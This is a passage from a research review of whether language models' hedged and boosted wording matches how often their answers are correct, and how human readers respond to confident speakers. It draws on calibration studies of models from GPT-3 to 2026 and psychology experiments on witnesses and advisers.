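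Zhou and colleagues' GPT-3 comparison is still the best answer to the objection for hedges and boosters. The base model and the model with only supervised fine-tuning both used more hedges than boosters, and only the RLHF model used more boosters than hedges. But the comparison covers a single, old family of models, and the three may have differed in more than their last stage of training. No similar comparison separates the training stages for "underscore" or "crucial".

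The evidence that preference tuning is the cause is therefore strongest for one habit, avoiding hedges when answering questions. Human raters, a reward model and model reviewers all rated hedged text lower, and GPT-3's shift away from hedges came with RLHF. Something after base training clearly causes the use of importance markers, but the evidence that raters like them is weak. Most of the evidence on boosters is against preference tuning as the cause.

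Researchers could test this properly with OLMo, because its developers publish the training data and describe each stage. They could ask the model the same questions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after training with verifiable rewards, and count hedges and boosters each time. They could also repeat the DPO stage with preference data in which hedged and plain answers win equally often. Juzek and colleagues propose a similar experiment in which developers add a bias in controlled amounts and check whether it appears in the model's behaviour. If the hedges had already disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, the remedy would be to change the example answers rather than the raters.

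## Whether confident wording goes with correct answers

Unhedged answers mislead nobody if they are all correct. The third premise of the argument is that assistants also leave hedges out of wrong answers, so their wording is a poor guide to which answers are right. To test this, researchers need a large set of answers marked right or wrong and a way to score how confidently each one is worded.

### Turning words into probabilities

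Let r(w) be the average probability that readers assign to a claim worded as w. A model is linguistically calibrated if, for every probability p, a fraction p of its claims with r(w) = p are correct. For example, if readers take "probably" to mean 70%, then 70% of a calibrated model's claims with "probably" should be true.

The values of r have to come from readers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took their values from earlier research in psychology and decision science. Their table covers 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase, and ranges from 0 for "impossible" through 50% for "toss-up" to 99% for "definite". If an answer contains several phrases, they average the values. The table gives no value for an answer without any such phrase, such as "It's Nouakchott".

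In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had online workers rate whole sentences for confidence from 0 to 100. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings of new sentences, including plain statements. Its predictions were typically about 7 points from the human ratings, while GPT-5's own estimates were off by about 14. The team discarded ratings far from the average, so the remaining ratings overstate how much the workers agreed. The team acknowledges that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%.

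Language models are a risky substitute for human readers here. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them different numbers. Among human readers, Terranova and colleagues found that Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful phrases higher probabilities than speakers of the other languages studied did, while Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower ones.

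### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by the confidence that the wording conveys, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight. If band b contains n(b) of the N answers, the error is

sum over all bands of (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

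Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, half of them boosted and half hedged.

| Wording | Answers | Readers' probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 50 | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Hedged | 50 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. All of it comes from the boosted answers, which readers trust too much. The formula treats too much trust and too little trust the same, so the error would also be 0.15 if readers gave the boosted answers a 60% chance of being correct and 90% of them were.

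If half of a model's answers are correct, wording every answer so that readers give it a 50% chance of being correct would reduce calibration error to zero, but readers couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

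In the example, 30 of the 50 correct answers are boosted and 30 of the 50 incorrect ones are hedged. If each correct answer is paired with each incorrect one, the correct answer sounds more confident in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and the two tie in 48%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. It would be 0.5 if all the answers were worded with the same confidence.

### Faithful wording and accurate wording

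Wording can also be judged by whether it matches the model's internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this faithfulness. They estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question 20 more times and counting the share of new answers that don't contradict the original. For a response with n claims, let r(i) be the probability a reader would give claim i from the wording alone, and m(i) the model's internal confidence in it. The faithfulness of the response is

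1 − (1/n) × sum of |r(i) − m(i)|

A model's wording can match its internal confidence and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about popular misconceptions, gets 70 right, and never changes an answer when asked again. If it begins every answer with "certainly", and readers take that as 100%, its faithfulness is a perfect 1 but its calibration error is 0.30. If it uses "probably" instead, and readers take that as 70%, its calibration error is zero but its faithfulness falls to 0.70. The model can meet both standards only if its internal confidence is calibrated.

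Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call errors made with high internal confidence "honest mistakes". They argue that developers should aim for faithfulness because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas removing every error would require a reliable way to tell true answers from false ones. This is a sensible engineering goal, but it isn't enough for the reader. A patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin on a chatbot's advice faces the same risk of bleeding even if the model had high internal confidence in that advice.

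The third premise is about correctness, so calibration is the standard for judging it. Faithfulness helps to explain why a model's wording is miscalibrated. Unfaithful wording may leave out information that the model has. If the wording is faithful but still miscalibrated, the model's internal confidence is wrong, and better wording alone won't fix that.

### Results from 2023 to early 2025

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of boosted and hedged answers from nine 2023 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 53% of boosted answers were correct, compared with 32% of hedged ones. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but a reader who saw "I'm certain" should have given the answer only slightly better than even odds of being correct. Hedges reflected accuracy better than boosters did, because hedged answers were correct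 not much more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five GPT and Gemini models on short factual questions and scored how faithfully the models' wording reflected their internal confidence. They gave equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. The models never hedged when simply asked a question, so they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but most stayed below 0.60.

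Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended this to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the models were not told to express uncertainty. They rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each set, though choosing prompts this way inflates the scores.

Both teams used a language model to judge how confident the wording sounded. The *MetaFaith* team found that the 2024 scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of hedging phrases, compared with 0.67 for their own method. The exact scores from 2024 are therefore doubtful, but the absence of hedges is still clear because a reader can see it without any scoring method.

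### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

A model might use "fairly certain" consistently but not in the way people do, for example for answers that are right 55% of the time. Readers could then learn what the phrase means when that model uses it, just as they learn that a particular friend says "definitely" to mean "maybe".

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether confident wording goes with correct answers in seven models, using seven sets of questions on subjects including medicine, law and mathematics. For each marker of confidence or doubt, they measured how often answers containing it were right on part of a question set, then used those rates to predict accuracy on other questions. The predictions had an average calibration error of 8 percentage points on the rest of the same set and 18 points on a different set.

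The ranking of markers by accuracy also changed between question sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21 between rankings. If answers marked "fairly certain" were correct more often than those marked "likely" on one set, the order was often reversed on another. A marker's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set, so a reader who learned what "fairly certain" meant from easy questions would trust it too much on hard ones.

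*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) reports a similar test on 13 models, using internal confidence instead of correctness. For GPT-5, the internal confidence behind a marker could be predicted to within 11 points on the same kind of question and 26 points on a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much steadier, at 8 and 12 points, but partly because its markers all had nearly the same internal confidence behind them, so readers could learn little about its confidence from which marker it used.

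In Liu and Cohan's study, the models seemed to keep the markers in a consistent order only when the ranking included unhedged answers. Without those answers, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers may therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedged, but not from whether it chose "likely" or "possibly".

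### Models of 2025 and 2026

Tao and colleagues tested whether confident wording went with correct answers in several models from 2025. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain question and the second is for a prompt that also told the model to hedge when unsure.

| Model | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
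|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48, 0.34 | 0.76, 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66, 0.63 | 0.47, 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30, 0.19 | 0.51, 0.70 |

When models were asked plain questions, the confidence of their wording predicted whether their answers were right no better than chance, or barely better, for GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. It was a much better predictor for GPT-5 mini, but the AUROC figures count refusals as zero confidence, so a model can score well by declining questions it would have got wrong. The calibration errors exclude refusals.

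SimpleQA is deliberately hard. Tao and colleagues also gave three of the models easier questions. Calibration error was much smaller on these for GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b, but not for Qwen3-235B. On real search queries, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.25 with a plain question, but its AUROC was only 0.54, so its wording was still almost useless for picking out the wrong answers.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models in May 2026, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, without asking them to express confidence. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response to the second version is to ask which chief, and the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When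 they did answer, 52% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions.

Hedged wording was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both versions, 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones were wrong, and hedging distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

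These proportions imply that the models hedged about 17% of their answers. If readers were 90% confident in the unhedged answers and 40% confident in the hedged ones, as in the worked example, the calibration error would be 0.83 × 0.30 + 0.17 × 0.04, or about 0.26. Nearly all of that error would come from the unhedged answers.

Only 2% of the wrong answers contained boosters such as "definitely", while 73% fell into a middle category of plain statements and answers with words like "likely" and "generally". Because the category included those words, the study somewhat overstates how many wrong answers came without a hedge. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning improved the calibration of GPT-5's wording, so it might do the same for these models.

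Recent models still overstate, at least on difficult factual questions, mainly by leaving out hedges. The results vary a good deal between models. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 81% for the older Gemma 3 27B. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts contained equal numbers of confident and doubtful sample answers. Online workers who reported advanced proficiency in the relevant language rated how certain GPT-4o's wording sounded. The table compares the error rate for all answers with the error rate for strongly worded ones, such as "I am 100% sure it is".

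| Share of answers that were wrong | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all answers | 33% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strongly worded | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were correct more often than its answers overall in every language, including Mandarin, where 18% of them were wrong, against 24% of all answers. Llama's strongly worded answers were no more likely to be correct than its others. In German, one in three of its answers was correct, regardless of wording.

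Rathi and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is worse outside English. This is partly because the models are less accurate in other languages but don't use correspondingly fewer boosters. How often GPT-4o sounded certain seems to depend more on the conventions of the language than on the model's accuracy. It was right 77% of the time in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, but it hedged 59% of its Japanese answers and worded 80% of its Mandarin answers strongly.

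Terranova and colleagues also found better calibration in English than in the other languages they tested, although the difference from French could be due to chance. Differences in accuracy didn't fully explain the gap. The models' wording was sometimes too cautious as well, conveying less than 25% confidence on four-option questions, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

### When an accurate model may sound sure

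Someone might object that this matters less as models improve. A model that is right 99% of the time can reasonably use confident wording, and hedging every answer because of the remaining 1% would waste the reader's time. If readers take its plain statements as 99% likely to be true, its wording is perfectly calibrated without hedges.

The objection holds if the errors are scattered at random, because the model could then only hedge every answer or an arbitrary few, and neither would help. It fails if the errors occur mostly in answers that the model could have identified as doubtful.

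Suppose an assistant answers 900 easy questions and gets one wrong, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 40 wrong. Its overall accuracy is about 96%. If it states every answer without hedging and readers have 96% confidence in each one, the calibration error is about zero when all 1,000 answers are grouped in a single confidence band. But a reader with time to check only 100 answers would have to pick them at random, and would find about four of the 41 errors. If the assistant had hedged the 100 hard answers, the reader could have checked those and found 40. High accuracy justifies a confident tone on the easy questions, but the assistant still needs to mark the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

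Current models can't mark all their wrong answers as doubtful. Yona, Geva and Matias report that measures of internal confidence typically reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a model at the low end of that range, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by refusing doubtful questions meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. Hedging loses less information, because the reader still gets the answer along with the warning.

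The models in Tao and colleagues' tests had information about their likely errors that their ordinary wording left out. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure. GPT-5 barely improved with the same instruction, but it reached 0.72 when asked for a percentage instead of words.

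## Why people treat a confident speaker as a knowledgeable one

The fourth premise is that readers treat confident wording as evidence that a claim is right. Researchers have tested this with human speakers since the 1970s. Their experiments mostly support it, but also show that people can quickly lose trust in a confident speaker once they learn the speaker was wrong.

### The confidence heuristic

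*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that were reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

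Suppose the two advisers forecast the same ten stocks, and seven rise. The moderate adviser gave each stock a 70% chance of rising, and the extreme one gave each a 95% chance. Both got the direction right seven times, but only the moderate adviser's percentages were accurate. A standard score for forecasts averages the squared distance between each probability and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. On this score, where lower is better, the moderate adviser gets 0.21 and the extreme one gets 0.27.

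In Price and Stone's third experiment, the advisers' confidence affected how often the students thought each adviser had got the direction right. Price and Stone explain this with a rule of thumb they call the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and makes more correct predictions.

Treating a confident speaker as knowledgeable can work well. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in many earlier experiments, advisers who felt more confident were more accurate, so it made sense to listen to them. But the paper also cites studies in which the relationship between confidence and accuracy was weak or absent.

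People who enjoy thinking hard seem to use the heuristic too. Price and Stone found some evidence that students like this preferred the extreme adviser more strongly than other students did. But in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. These results may be compatible, since a person can enjoy thinking without being inclined to question a first impression. Advisers in the second study also seemed more expert when their confidence varied more between forecasts.

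### Hedges and intensifiers in court

Research on witnesses suggests that hedges make a speaker less credible, but it doesn't show that boosters help. For *The Power of Language* (1978), Conley, O'Barr and Lind recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974, more than 150 hours of speech. Some witnesses combined hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("uh"), polite forms ("sir"), a questioning intonation and frequent intensifiers. The researchers called this the powerless style because witnesses with little social power used it most, especially those who were poor and uneducated. Women used it more than men, but expert witnesses of both sexes and well-educated men in white-collar jobs tended to avoid it.

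They count the boosters "definitely" and "surely" among intensifiers, and suggest that a witness who uses such words all the time may give the impression that her other statements needn't be taken seriously.

In one example, a lawyer asks how long the witness waited for an ambulance. The powerless answer begins "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes", and the powerful one begins "Twenty minutes." When the lawyer asks how long the witness has lived in the town, the powerless answer is "All my life, really", and the powerful one is the same without "really". The powerful witness in these examples makes plain statements and never claims to be certain.

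The researchers then had actors record testimony in different styles, and students at the University of North Carolina rated the speakers. Conley and colleagues concluded that fairly subtle differences in style can influence jurors and that coaching can make a witness more credible. *Ethnography and Experimentation* (O'Barr and Lind, 1981) reports that witnesses who said things like "I guess" and "uh" seemed less competent.

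Comparing whole speech styles can't show which feature makes listeners think less of a speaker. A juror might dislike "uh" but not mind "I think", or might prefer shorter answers. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) tested hedges and hesitations in a simulated trial and found that speakers who used few of either seemed the most authoritative and attractive. Both features also affected whether listeners thought the defendant was guilty. A later experiment, *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, found that the effect of hedges on a speaker's perceived authority depended on the speaker's expertise.

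Neither experiment varied intensifiers, so neither shows whether "definitely" helps or harms a witness who speaks fluently and doesn't hedge. That question is more relevant to chatbots, because their answers contain no "uh" or rising intonation.

### "Clearly" in legal briefs

Writing manuals for lawyers warn that boosters can backfire. *Intensifiers Part 1*, from the University of Texas, quotes two of these manuals. According to one, readers take "clearly" and "obviously" as compensation for a weak argument, and according to the other, beginning a sentence with "obviously" or "undoubtedly" makes most readers think the opposite.

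The guide also describes a 2008 study by Lance Long and William Christensen of briefs submitted to the US Supreme Court. Briefs with more intensifiers were more often on the losing side, especially when they came from the party bringing the appeal. But according to LexBlog, Long's research found a positive correlation between some intensifiers and success on appeal. Both descriptions could be right if intensifiers as a whole correlated with losing and a few of them correlated with winning.

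Even a firm correlation between "clearly" and losing wouldn't show that the word causes the loss. A lawyer with a decisive precedent can cite it, while one without a precedent may have little to offer except "clearly". The word would then be a sign of a weak case, and a judge would be right to be suspicious of it. Judges also read the opposing brief, where the other side will usually point out an unjustified "clearly", while someone asking a chatbot a question has no opposing brief to read.

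### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Confidence can also backfire with ordinary listeners once they discover a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments, which Jarrett summarises in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which the main witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. In half the versions, the witness was also wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room.

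In one experiment, students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one, but this reversed when the testimony contained a mistake. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who didn't. The experiment was small, with about 12 students per version, but a second one with 103 participants and two conflicting witnesses to a car accident produced a similar reversal.

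The researchers think this happens because people judge a speaker's calibration as well as her accuracy. A witness who says "I'm not sure" and is wrong has warned her listeners that she might be. In later work, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) proposed that listeners assume a stranger's confidence is justified until they get evidence about how well it matches her accuracy. Their experiments also suggested that a mistake damages a speaker's credibility less when she had good reason to believe what she said.

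*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) repeated this work online and extended it. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who disagreed about which driver was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger. Only one witness was confident about the passenger. Participants chose which witness to believe, then chose again after learning whether the identification was correct, and again after learning how good the evidence for it had been.

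In the first experiment (108 participants), both witnesses were wrong, but their mistake was understandable because the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In the second (109 participants), both were right by luck, and camera footage showed that the passenger had kept his back to them. The table shows the share of participants who believed the confident witness.

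| What participants had learned | Witnesses wrong, with strong evidence | Witnesses right, with weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The statements only | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the identification was correct | 22% | 74% |
| How good the evidence was | 63% | 49% |

People therefore excuse a confident mistake that anyone might have made, and they mark down a confident guess that happened to be right. In the first experiment, though, the confident witness's credibility rating recovered only to slightly below its starting level. The design may also exaggerate how attentive people are, because participants received each new fact separately and then answered the same questions again. Few readers of a chatbot's answer get such clear prompts to reconsider.

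Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, tested whether listeners punish misplaced confidence itself or just bad advice. Participants tended to follow a confident adviser over an unconfident one who gave the same advice, but they trusted the unconfident adviser more after the advice turned out to be bad. Other participants chose between advisers who differed in competence, and followed the more competent one. When that advice also turned out to be bad, the competent adviser lost less trust than the confident one had. Both had given bad advice that people followed, so the extra loss seems to be a penalty for expressing confidence.

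The penalty may depend on putting the confidence into words. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 online participants choose a partner for a task with a cash prize. Half read written statements from two candidates. One was confident of having done better than the vast majority of people in a practice round, and the other expected to have scored below average. The remaining participants watched videos in which the candidates said nothing about their scores, but one sprawled in his chair and spoke firmly while the other hunched forward and spoke timidly.

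At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. Then the researchers revealed that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among readers but only to 67% among viewers. In a repeat with 201 participants and a different task, the final figures were 36% and 66%. The researchers argue that support held up among viewers because a sprawling posture isn't clearly a claim about anything, so a low score doesn't prove it wrong.

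### When nobody can check

All these reversals happened after someone revealed the truth, but Sah and colleagues examined what happens when nobody does. They asked people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. People could then revise their estimates after seeing one from an adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30% sure, and each kind could be consistently right or consistently wrong.

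The researchers measured an adviser's influence by how far people moved towards the advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If someone guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from the adviser and settles on 164, the influence is 14/20, or 0.7.

In the first study, 184 people learned the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 compared with 0.54). Confidence had no significant effect on influence.

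In the second study, some of the 377 people learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some never learned, and some could give up a lottery ticket to find out. The table shows the advisers' average influence.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
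| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, advisers who were always wrong had as much influence as those who were always right. This doesn't make the participants gullible. If a better-informed person is 95% sure of one estimate and 30% sure of another, the first deserves more weight, and the participants had no way of knowing that the advisers' percentages were meaningless.

More worryingly, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Both groups faced the same high price of one ticket, which was half the most anyone could earn from a photograph. The adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to buy the feedback that could have shown that confidence to be unjustified.

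### Doubts that cost an adviser nothing

Advisers need not hide their doubts from people who can't check the advice, but how they express those doubts matters. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants made forecasts after receiving advice. As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another.

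An adviser can be uncertain about an event but confident in what she knows about it. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain expresses doubt about the rain but not about her competence, whereas one who says "I'm not sure, maybe it'll rain" expresses doubt about both. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that when participants chose directly between two advisers, most favoured the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked hearing from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

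In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people numerical estimates with or without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always significant. An adviser can therefore be honest about uncertainty and still persuade people who prefer confident speakers. The findings also suggest that vague hedges such as "I'm not sure" reduce trust more than precise ones do.

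### The accountability argument

These findings support a defence of the confidence heuristic. If speakers are penalised for misplaced confidence, they have a reason to save "certainly" for well-grounded claims, and listeners are right to trust it. Vullioud and colleagues describe expressing confidence as a commitment, in which the speaker accepts a loss of reputation if the message proves unreliable. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, the economist David de Meza similarly argues that excessive self-belief can carry information because it "carries a price".

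A simple model shows how much depends on listeners noticing mistakes. Suppose a speaker gains 1 point whenever she boosts a claim, because people are readier to accept it, and loses 10 if the claim is wrong and someone notices. Hedging gains and loses nothing. If she gives the claim a probability p of being right, and listeners notice a fraction q of mistakes, boosting earns her on average

1 − 10q(1 − p)

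This is positive when p is greater than 1 − 1/(10q). The last column of the table assumes that her claims' probabilities of being true are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that she judges those probabilities correctly.

| Share of mistakes that listeners notice | Boosting pays when she is at least this sure | Share of boosted claims that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
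| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% |

The word "certainly" is a very good sign that a speaker is knowledgeable when listeners notice every mistake. If they notice only one in ten, she benefits from boosting every claim, and the word no longer carries any information.

Confidence itself makes the problem worse by lowering q, the chance that listeners notice a mistake. Sah and colleagues' participants bought feedback for 12.6% of photographs when the adviser was confident and 31.6% when the adviser was unconfident. If listeners noticed 31.6% of mistakes, the speaker in the model should boost only claims she is at least 68% sure of. If they noticed 12.6%, the threshold would fall to 21%, so she should boost many claims she thinks are probably false.

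### Whether the argument extends to chatbots

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard to spot. Suppose someone asks 20 factual questions a week, the chatbot gets two of them wrong, and she notices one error in ten. She will catch a mistake about once every five weeks. A million such users would get two million wrong answers a week and notice 200,000 of them, but each would know only about the ones she caught herself. A village doctor who made that many mistakes would soon be known for them, because her patients talk to one another.

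A penalty also has to affect whatever determines the wording. A witness who loses credibility can speak more cautiously next time, but a language model isn't penalized when a user stops trusting it, and its wording changes only if its developer changes the model or its instructions. The developer may lose a subscriber but can't tell from the cancellation that a misplaced "certainly" was the reason. Training could supply the penalty if raters marked down confident errors. But in the assertiveness experiment described earlier, assertive wording distorted raters' judgments of how many errors an answer contained, so training may reward some of the confidence it should penalize.

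Developers do have a strong reason to make models accurate. A large developer has far more to lose than a witness who testifies once, and researchers can put thousands of questions to a model and publish its error rate, which nobody does for a village doctor. But developers have a reason to make the wording calibrated only if customers care about that too. On any test that counts only correct answers, a model that is right 90% of the time and never hedges will beat one that is right 88% of the time and flags most of its errors.

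Like the candidates who expressed confidence through posture, a chatbot that writes "It's Nouakchott" hasn't stated how sure it is, so it may lose less trust when it's wrong than one that writes "I'm 100% certain." The comparison is imperfect, because the plain answer still makes a claim that can prove false, while a posture does not. But if it holds even partly, removing boosters from a model's answers would make people lose less trust in it after a mistake, without making mistakes any rarer.

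The main reply is that users can learn from errors and withdraw their trust. Participants in most of these experiments withdrew it when they learned the truth, although those who had watched the confident candidate on video mostly still preferred him. Users may not need anyone to tell them the right answers. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* proposes that people judge advisers partly by whether the advice agrees with opinions they already hold confidently. For example, a nurse who asks a chatbot about drugs she knows well can estimate how far to trust it on drugs she doesn't. In the study's experiments, people correctly learned advisers' accuracy and calibration without feedback, provided their own errors were independent of the advisers'.

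The reply is strongest where feedback is quick and easy to get. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code finds out within seconds whether it crashes, much as the participants learned the correct weight after each photograph. The reply is weaker for a patient who asks a single question about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, because she can be harmed before she learns anything about the chatbot's record.

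The same study found that learning also goes wrong when the adviser and the listener share mistakes. Models are trained largely on human writing, so they probably share some of their users' misconceptions. A user who believes a popular myth and sees a chatbot confirm it will count the wrong answer in the chatbot's favour.

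## What hedged and boosted answers do to readers' beliefs

Readers might not treat a chatbot's "I am certain" the way they treat a courtroom witness's or a financial adviser's, so several teams have tested the wording of language models directly. They show people a model's answers, vary how confident the answers sound without changing their substance, and measure what readers come to believe.

The strongest evidence is that people believe a hedged answer less than a plain one. There is little evidence that they believe a boosted answer more than a plain one, and there seems to be no experiment that compares long answers differing only in their number of boosters. The complaint about boosters depends on these last two comparisons.

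### From "not sure" to "sure"

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions.

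In one group, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The other 179 participants read responses from models prompted to mention that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's responses were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long, respectively. Each person in this second group saw a mixture of the nine combinations.

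Readers were most confident in answers with "I am sure", less confident in those with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those with "I am not sure". This held for all three models. For each difference, the data were more than 100 times more likely if the wording affected confidence than if it had no effect.

The participants had little else to judge the answers by. Those with multiple-choice questions also picked an answer themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

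However, the prompts also changed the content of the explanations. To get a doubtful explanation, the researchers asked the model why it wasn't sure, so it often gave reasons for doubt as well. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5's short "not sure" version suggests that the velocities may differ and ends by naming a different option as correct. A reader who then lost confidence in the original answer was reacting to this content as well as to the words "I am not sure".

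The nine-word versions avoid this problem, since "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" gives no reasons. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations in a more or less confident tone, and the results followed the same pattern. So the wording probably does matter, though its effect may be smaller than the one measured in the main experiment.

The design may also exaggerate the effect because someone who reads "I am not sure" on one question and "I am sure" on the next can hardly miss the contrast. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, assigned 5,151 people to see different indicators of confidence or sources, or none, next to a chatbot's response. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. Most of these indicators were labels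 or percentages rather than wording, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Hedged answers and plain ones

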